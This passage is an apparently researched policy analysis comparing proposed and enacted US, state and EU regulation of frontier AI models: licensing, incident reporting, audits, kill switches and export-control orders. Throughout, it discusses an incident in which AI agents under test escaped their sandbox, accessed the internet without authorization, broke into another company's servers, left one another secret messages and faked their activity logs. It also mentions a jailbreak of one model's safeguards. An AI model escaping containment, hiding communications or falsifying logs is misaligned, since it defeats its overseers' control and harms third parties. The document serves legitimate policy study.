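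Legislators later dropped the Division. The final bill sent certifications and incident reports to the attorney general, so no specialist office would have read what developers submitted. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. A state agency would have written rules on auditing and on which models the law covered, and updated the coverage rules every year. The Board would have had to approve these rules, and its members had to include people from the AI industry and the open-source community, along with experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity.

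New York's amended RAISE Act places an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. From January 2027, the office will receive incident reports, publish a yearly report and write rules to carry out the Act. Large developers must disclose their owners to the office in filed statements and pay assessments that cover its costs. The office cannot make a company change a model or delay a release, and it is the attorney general who sues for penalties.

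The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give similar powers to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to this official within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to send a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The second requirement would cover unreleased models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

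A large developer would need a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model, and would owe $10,000 for each day it did either without one. To register, the developer would have to identify its owners, offices and contacts and pay a fee. This is still far from a license, since the bill does not let the Under Secretary reject a complete filing because the model looks dangerous.

A specialist office that reads every developer's reports could notice when two companies have had the same problem, even if neither company knows about the other's. It could also change its rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute. In the July text, the Under Secretary would set the minimum contents of safety frameworks and review those rules at least once a year. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this authority as narrow. It is too narrow in one respect, because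 the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but could not lower it.

In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, or about 1.25 × 10^25. The FRONTIER Act would then not cover a model with that capability, and only Congress could extend the Act to include it.

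Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, thinks government rules are the wrong tool for a technology that is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. Capitol Releases quotes him as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a market of private verifiers, which Fathom exists to promote. His objection is stronger against detailed statutes than against an agency that can revise its rules, although federal rulemaking often takes more than a year.

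### Testing models and ordering corrections

Under the state laws, developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and their own staff do most of the testing. Rep. Sara Jacobs objects that companies are writing their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and at least 17 other organizations wrote to Senate leaders, asking them to let the government set mandatory safety standards. They argue that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

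Outside testing is also getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that it is increasingly difficult to understand why models do what they do. That is a reason to give evaluators deeper access, but it also means that government testers may miss what the company missed.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can already test models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the 10^25 threshold. The Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company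 with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. However, developers can release a model in Europe without prior approval.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the evaluators would test models before any deployment, including internal deployment, and that the models would have to meet government safety standards. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts leave the testing to independent verification organizations.

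Under the July FRONTIER text, these verifiers would also recommend corrections. A very large developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The Under Secretary would see the results and could order another assessment at any time. A developer that missed a deadline could owe up to $1 million a day, but the bill has no explicit penalty for one that responds on time and declines the recommendations. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that a Trahan aide expected the introduced bill to make the recommendations binding. The July text instead requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when a correction becomes mandatory.

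The American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September 2026, would put the NSA in charge of mandatory reviews of AI models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the bill as part of a turn toward national security. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian agency, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 already gives it a role in deciding which models need review. However, an intelligence agency works in secret, so other developers and the public would learn little from its findings. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might see a model that is good at hacking as a useful tool.

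### Stopping a model before it does harm

A regulator's biggest advantage over a court is that it can act before anyone is hurt. The July FRONTIER text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. An order would also apply to later versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, to new models trained largely on the model's outputs.

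The process has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary must let the developer respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. Breaking an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who breaks one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

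The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from customers the year before. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026), Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair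 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill would not have applied to that incident. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only systems that the company offers to others. The break-in began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model.

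The FRONTIER Act would have helped a little more. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI might have had to report the agents' unauthorized internet access in late May or early June. But the Act does not define loss of control, and OpenAI could have argued that agents that still responded to their operators were under control. Even if OpenAI had reported the incident, the Secretary could not have stopped the test without finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and few officials would have made that finding because agents had gone online. The SAFE AI Act looks stronger in this case because its evaluators would have had to test the research model before OpenAI used it internally.

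A developer's own shutdown mechanism may also fail when it is most needed. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot switch off downloaded copies of an open-weight model or an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. For these models, the time to intervene is before release.

### Licensing

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff compared AI with social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), written in September. He thinks Congress failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves.

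A licensing law requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government has to show that the model is dangerous before the Commerce Secretary can keep a suspension in force. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because an uncertain official would keep the model off the market under a licensing law but leave it on under the FRONTIER Act. That is a good reason to license models that could cause a catastrophe, since there might be no proof of danger until the catastrophe happens. But if nobody knows how to show that a frontier model is safe, the licensing office will either refuse every model or approve some on weak evidence.

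A license for release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as requiring approval to release a model, so a company could apparently train one and use it internally without a license. The SAFE AI Act closes this gap with tests before internal use.

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would license AI companies as well as their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which she has published as a framework but not introduced. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release. Much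 of the framework concerns market power and workers' rights, including a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. The safety argument for a regulator does not require those provisions, and having Congress vote on each large company would invite heavy lobbying.

Licensing has had prominent support within the industry. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block models after independent testing and that evaluators should have "employee-like" access inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

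### Licensing without a statute

The federal government already approves some releases. The June executive order asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. It also directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for deciding which models to cover (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

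That month OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the administration's "green light" for a broad launch in July formalized government approval. By mid-October the administration still had not published its review framework. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

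Anthropic's experience shows what can happen without a public procedure. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers had reportedly got around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking tasks, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI*. It could not check users' nationality in time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned 19 days later under a private agreement that gave other companies no clear guidance. A White House official said export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to cooperate.

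The episode supports a rule-of-law argument for a regulator that appeals even to people who doubt that models are dangerous. In a letter that the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026) published in August, senators argued that a predictable review process needs a statute, and that clear standards would preserve companies' incentive to build American models. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for an order, notice to Congress within three days, and a hearing decision within 30 days of the developer's application. It would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

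These protections are weaker than they look. A provisional order can last 45 days, and until it became final, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it. The whole Fable 5 shutdown could have begun and ended within that period. An administration could also avoid the procedure by citing a different ground, such as foreign access to a sensitive technology.

### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

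AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If they came to do nearly all of it, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, capabilities might advance faster than anyone could test them. The proposals on this subject range from watching to prohibition:

- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop new models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.
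- Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits about self-improvement, and expand incident reporting (Lau and colleagues attribute these details to Politico).
- The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set limits on the growth of capabilities, or on what developers put into building models, and require a specified level of human oversight.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

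*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision adds self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. She has published a section-by-section outline of the revision but no bill text. In California, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January 2027.

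The SAFE AI Act contains the most unusual power in any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on capabilities would be hard to enforce, because officials would need a measure of capability that developers could not game. It would be more practical for CAISI to limit inputs, for instance by capping the share of a company's computing that goes to research and development and checking the company's records of chip use. Amodei has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor, and compliance with that would be even easier to check.

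A cap would bind only companies subject to American law. It would give developers more time for testing if foreign rivals were well behind or accepted similar limits. Otherwise, the United States might lose its lead.

### Capture

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. The risk is high here because a handful of developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year may hesitate to block the release of its models. Evaluators who work inside a company may also start to see its problems as their own. To reduce the same risk at nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. The SAFE AI Act could adopt a similar limit and require a waiting period before evaluators take jobs in the industry.

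Leaving safety checks to companies is also risky. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. An agency with enough engineers of its own has less need to delegate.

The regulator may also face pressure from its superiors. All three main federal bills put it in the Commerce Department, whose usual job is to promote American business. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue or end an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about the chipmaker. Senior officials have also reportedly discussed having the government buy stakes in AI companies.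 A Secretary would be less likely to suspend a model if doing so cut the value of the government's shares.

An administration could also use licensing to punish a company it disliked. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for foreign adversaries, while the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with the company. Public standards, written reasons and quick court review would make both favoritism and retaliation harder. These safeguards matter more in a bill that requires licensing than in one that requires only reporting, because unfairly refusing to approve a product does much more damage than unfairly demanding paperwork.

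### Delay

A review before release delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. In the worked example, the $50 million precaution prevented $80 million of expected harm, for a net gain of $30 million. Suppose the developer has skipped the precaution, and a one-month government review might discover the omission. If the release would earn $60 million over a year, the delay costs the developer $5 million, and the review is worthwhile if its chance of discovering the omission is above about 17%. But if users gain four times as much as the developer earns, the delay costs $25 million in total, and the chance must be above about 83%. Reviews therefore make most sense for the few models whose potential harm is very large.

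Deadlines would limit delays, though they can make reviewers careless. In a 2008 study of the Food and Drug Administration, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons. More reviewers would let an agency work quickly and carefully.

The bills would also not take effect immediately. The last column of the table assumes that each federal bill becomes law on 1 March 2027.

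| Measure | When the powers begin | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers' duties first, enforcement a year later | August 2025 and August 2026 |
| New York's office | When the amended RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: emergency orders | On enactment | 1 March 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act: main rules | Within 180 days | 28 August 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act: registration, frameworks and compliance audits | After one year | 1 March 2028 |
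| AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown rules | Within 90 days | 30 May 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act: emergency halting orders | Almost immediately | Spring 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act: most other measures | After 18 months | 1 September 2028 |

Hashim and colleagues give no start date for the MONITOR Act, but they call the SAFE AI Act's 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI. Some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027, over a year before most of the Act would apply. The FRONTIER Act's most important check could also take about 18 months to begin. The licensing rules for verifiers could take 180 days, and very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed a suitable one.

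Both bills sensibly make emergency powers available first. But for more than a year, the Secretary would have to use them without the tests that are supposed to reveal an emergency. Congress could shorten this gap by letting CAISI's evaluators into companies as soon as a bill passed, while officials still wrote the standards.

### Staff and money

CAISI is the obvious body to do the testing, but it is small. The spending package that Congress moved in January 2026 allowed it up to $10 million (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Reliable public figures for its headcount are scarce, but the budget sets a rough limit. At $250,000 a person, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The package also gave at least $55 million to AI measurement work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of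 Standards and Technology, and some of that money could help with testing.

For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, and the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many work on other parts of the AI Act.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint that made model release depend on CAISI's approval, and warned that such a requirement is only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. An understaffed office would have to delay every release or approve models without serious testing. The same review suggested that, with about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. One office could get to know that many companies well.

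The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have written CAISI into law under a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary and authorized $100 million a year for it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act gives the main duties to the new Under Secretary and authorizes no specific budget. Its fees on developers cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to appropriate money every year for rulemaking, verifier licensing and emergency investigations.

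Pay is a harder problem than headcount. Placing twenty evaluators at each of five companies would cost $25 million a year at $250,000 a person. But the general federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and experienced researchers at the leading labs can earn over $1 million. If the government had to spend $1 million on each evaluator, the same 100 people would cost $100 million, all of CAISI's budget in the June draft. Charging developers for the regulator's costs, as New York does, would make this affordable, since $100 million is about an eighth of 1% of what Anthropic raised in its November share sale. Congress would still have to exempt the evaluators from the normal pay limits.

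## The case for relying on existing officials, courts and private verifiers

A new regulator would need a budget, a staff and an exemption from federal pay limits before it could examine any models. Some legislators and companies would rather rely on existing attorneys general, emergency agencies, courts and private firms that inspect developers for a fee. The Hugging Face break-in has tested part of this approach. Without creating a new agency, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than four months after the company disclosed its role. But the state's frontier AI law had not required OpenAI to report the incident, so the public learned of its role from the company itself.

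### Incident reports and the attorney general in California

Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general enforces the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), either office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Large developers also send the Office quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these summaries could become a formality unless someone at the Office analyzes them.

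The law did not cover the break-in. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The incident caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations like the hacking test OpenAI was running.

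Excluding tests makes sense when engineers provoke a model on a closed system, because they are looking for misbehavior. It makes much less sense once the model has left the test and broken into another company's servers. OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential data.

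It is too early to tell how well the system works for incidents that do qualify. The Office does not have to start publishing yearly anonymized totals until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying. No penalty under SB 53 has become public in the law's first eleven months.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on older law. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other people's systems. He also calls its conduct a public nuisance, which IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Los Angeles Times' *California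 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for the company. His other requests matter more. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

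An attorney general sees much less than an inspector would. In his complaint, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on these claims. If the company withholds records, Bonta has to ask a judge to order their release, which can take months.

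Old, broad laws have one advantage over SB 53 in that a developer cannot avoid them by staying outside a list of reportable incidents. But they can also require judges to do a regulator's job. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that eight states suing OpenAI want courts to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. A judge who agreed would have to decide what "adequate" means without technical staff.

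### The Illinois audits

Illinois sends incident reports to its attorney general as well as its emergency agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), so the official who can sue learns of incidents directly. Its larger addition is a yearly independent audit of compliance, required from 1 January 2028 for frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

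Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer hires its own auditor. FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* says the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The law also governs the auditor's access, how long the developer keeps the results, and what the developer must publish, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

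Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a senior manager will review every monitoring alarm within a day and record the decision. An auditor can compare the alarm log with the manager's records and find any alarm that nobody reviewed. At OpenAI, an audit of that promise could have examined what staff did about the alarm of 27 June. If the developer promised only to take alarms "seriously", the auditor would have almost nothing to check.

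Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audit a move from transparency to verification. That description is fair, though the auditor checks the company against promises it wrote itself. The audit is also yearly, so it could easily miss a problem like OpenAI's, which grew from unauthorized internet access to a break-in within about two months.

California could have had audits sooner under SB 1047, which would have required them every year. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

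### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives private firms the harder job of judging whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The new Under Secretary would license these independent verification organizations, and each very large developer would have to retain one for continuous assessment. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It could subcontract specialized work, such as biological testing, but would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

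According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the verifier would check whether the precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the worked example, the release earned $60 million and carried $100 million of expected harm, or $20 million if the developer took a $50 million precaution. If the $60 million were the whole benefit, the model would pass only with the precaution. But if users gained another $240 million, the total benefit would be $300 million and the model would pass either way. The developer could then skip the precaution, even though it would prevent $80 million of expected harm. A better test would be whether the developer has taken every precaution that is worth its cost.

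Verifiers would also struggle to measure the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a different proposal, warns that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Two competent verifiers could therefore examine the same model and disagree, and the developer would prefer the more lenient one.

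A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who can then suspend the model. For a lesser gap, the verifier can only recommend a correction, unless the Under Secretary's rules require one. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

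The official summary includes no limit on verifiers' fees and no specific rule on conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary could add both to the licensing rules. The bill forbids verifiers from making material misrepresentations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. Fathom relies mainly on competition and on the government's power to revoke a verifier's license for poor work. Revocation is a serious threat to a firm whose only business is verification, but poor work may not be obvious until something has gone wrong.

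### Anthropic's draft and the federal judge

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which the company has circulated among congressional offices, would bring in a court before the government could stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the main steps:

1. An evaluator that has registered with the Commerce Department periodically assesses the developer and its models.
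2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department may ask the federal district court in Washington to halt the model.
4. A judge decides.

The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. This list is narrower than California's, which includes chemical and nuclear weapons, so the risk from a model that helped someone make nerve gas might not qualify.

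Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions to the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI objects that the department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to the department's view. The judge would also have to weigh the harm to the developer. Calvin thinks the draft would stop states from suspending models to prevent catastrophes, which could defeat requests like those the eight states have made.

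Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compares the procedure with emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz points out that the workplace law is quicker, since a judge can issue a temporary order lasting up to five days before the employer has been notified. He would let officials stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders come closer to this.

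The strongest point in Anthropic's favor is that a judge with life tenure has less reason than a cabinet secretary to punish a company the president dislikes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI accepts that this could justify weaker shutdown powers, although he prefers the FRONTIER Act overall.

The draft might not give even Anthropic the protection it wants. CNA reports the draft would bar every other federal department from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. But Cimino says the draft would not replace export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

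After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic added two provisions to its proposal. One would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, and the other would require developers to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. The reporting rule would have required OpenAI to report the break-in. A court would have been unlikely to order a halt, because the department could hardly have shown an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

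### The White House accord

President Trump's executive order of 2 June made early government review of models voluntary. The order, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, expressly did not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The safety accord of 29 September is also voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: a developer should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

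National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares this with the way public companies audit their internal controls. It notes that the accord has no penalties, names no supervising agency and sets no technical standards for auditors. Financial auditors, by contrast, follow detailed standards, and a federal oversight board inspects their work.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed at a 3 December meeting with officials to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. But if the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

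Politics may influence the choice of auditor more than it appears to. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials have distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wants good relations with the White House therefore has a reason to avoid those groups, even though they have some of the most experienced evaluators.

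### The export-control order of June 2026

Ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The department had no general statutory power to halt dangerous models, so it used a statute meant for another purpose. The government published neither the department's order nor its legal basis, but according to Just Security the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology with both civilian and military uses.

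The law fitted the problem badly. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the order excluded users by nationality, even inside the United States. An American criminal could still have used the jailbreak, while a foreign engineer at an American hospital lost access to a tool for finding security flaws. The risk ended only when Anthropic disconnected everyone, which also ended all the benefits.

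It is also doubtful that the department had the power. Lawfare explains that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to some remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it.

Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic called the response "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could halt every developer's new models. House members from both parties asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment, according to Duncan (2026). In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) objected to the government's singling out one company's models. The controls lasted less than three weeks, so no court tested them.

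The order's speed counts in its favor. Officials acted within days of Fable 5's release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). No other arrangement discussed here could have stopped a model so quickly. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the department publish criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law. That would keep the speed and let developers know in advance what might lead to an order, but it would mean abandoning the claim that existing powers are enough.

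### Speed, cost and flexibility

Existing institutions can start sooner than new ones. California Attorney General Rob Bonta needed only a legal theory to go to court, while federal agencies can take years even to define their terms. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, there is still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

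Private auditors are also cheaper for taxpayers, because developers pay them. They can offer salaries that the government cannot, and can change their tests when the models change. This flexibility is valuable while nobody knows which precautions work. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that rules made too early may entrench bad methods, but waiting may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, because companies design and disclose their own precautions and government bodies check the claims. But they say California needs stronger evaluators and better incident reports for this to work.

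Supporters add that spreading the work among states, courts and private firms makes it harder for one administration to favor or punish a company. This is true, though state attorneys general are also politicians, and most must win elections.

### Who chooses the auditor

The best evidence about auditors whom companies choose and pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the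 limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. But none of the four American audit schemes assigns auditors or pays them from a pool. AEGIS sensibly forbids payment that depends on the result, but that does little if the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. Bullock warns that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Cimino says Anthropic is still working on how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

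The small number of developers makes this worse. If three verifiers split five large developers between them, each would have one or two clients, and losing one would cost it half or all of its income. Large accounting firms have thousands of clients, yet Arthur Andersen still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

Few groups can do this work. OpenAI brought in two, METR and Redwood Research, after the break-in. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Even so, METR reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Skilled outsiders can evidently find a great deal, but a company that invites them in can keep them from examining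 its decisions. A legal right of access, like those in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, would prevent such restrictions.

The table applies each scheme to late May 2026, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents going online without permission, and assumes the scheme was already running.

| Scheme | Who hires the auditor | What the auditor checks | What could have happened in late May |
|---|---|---|---|
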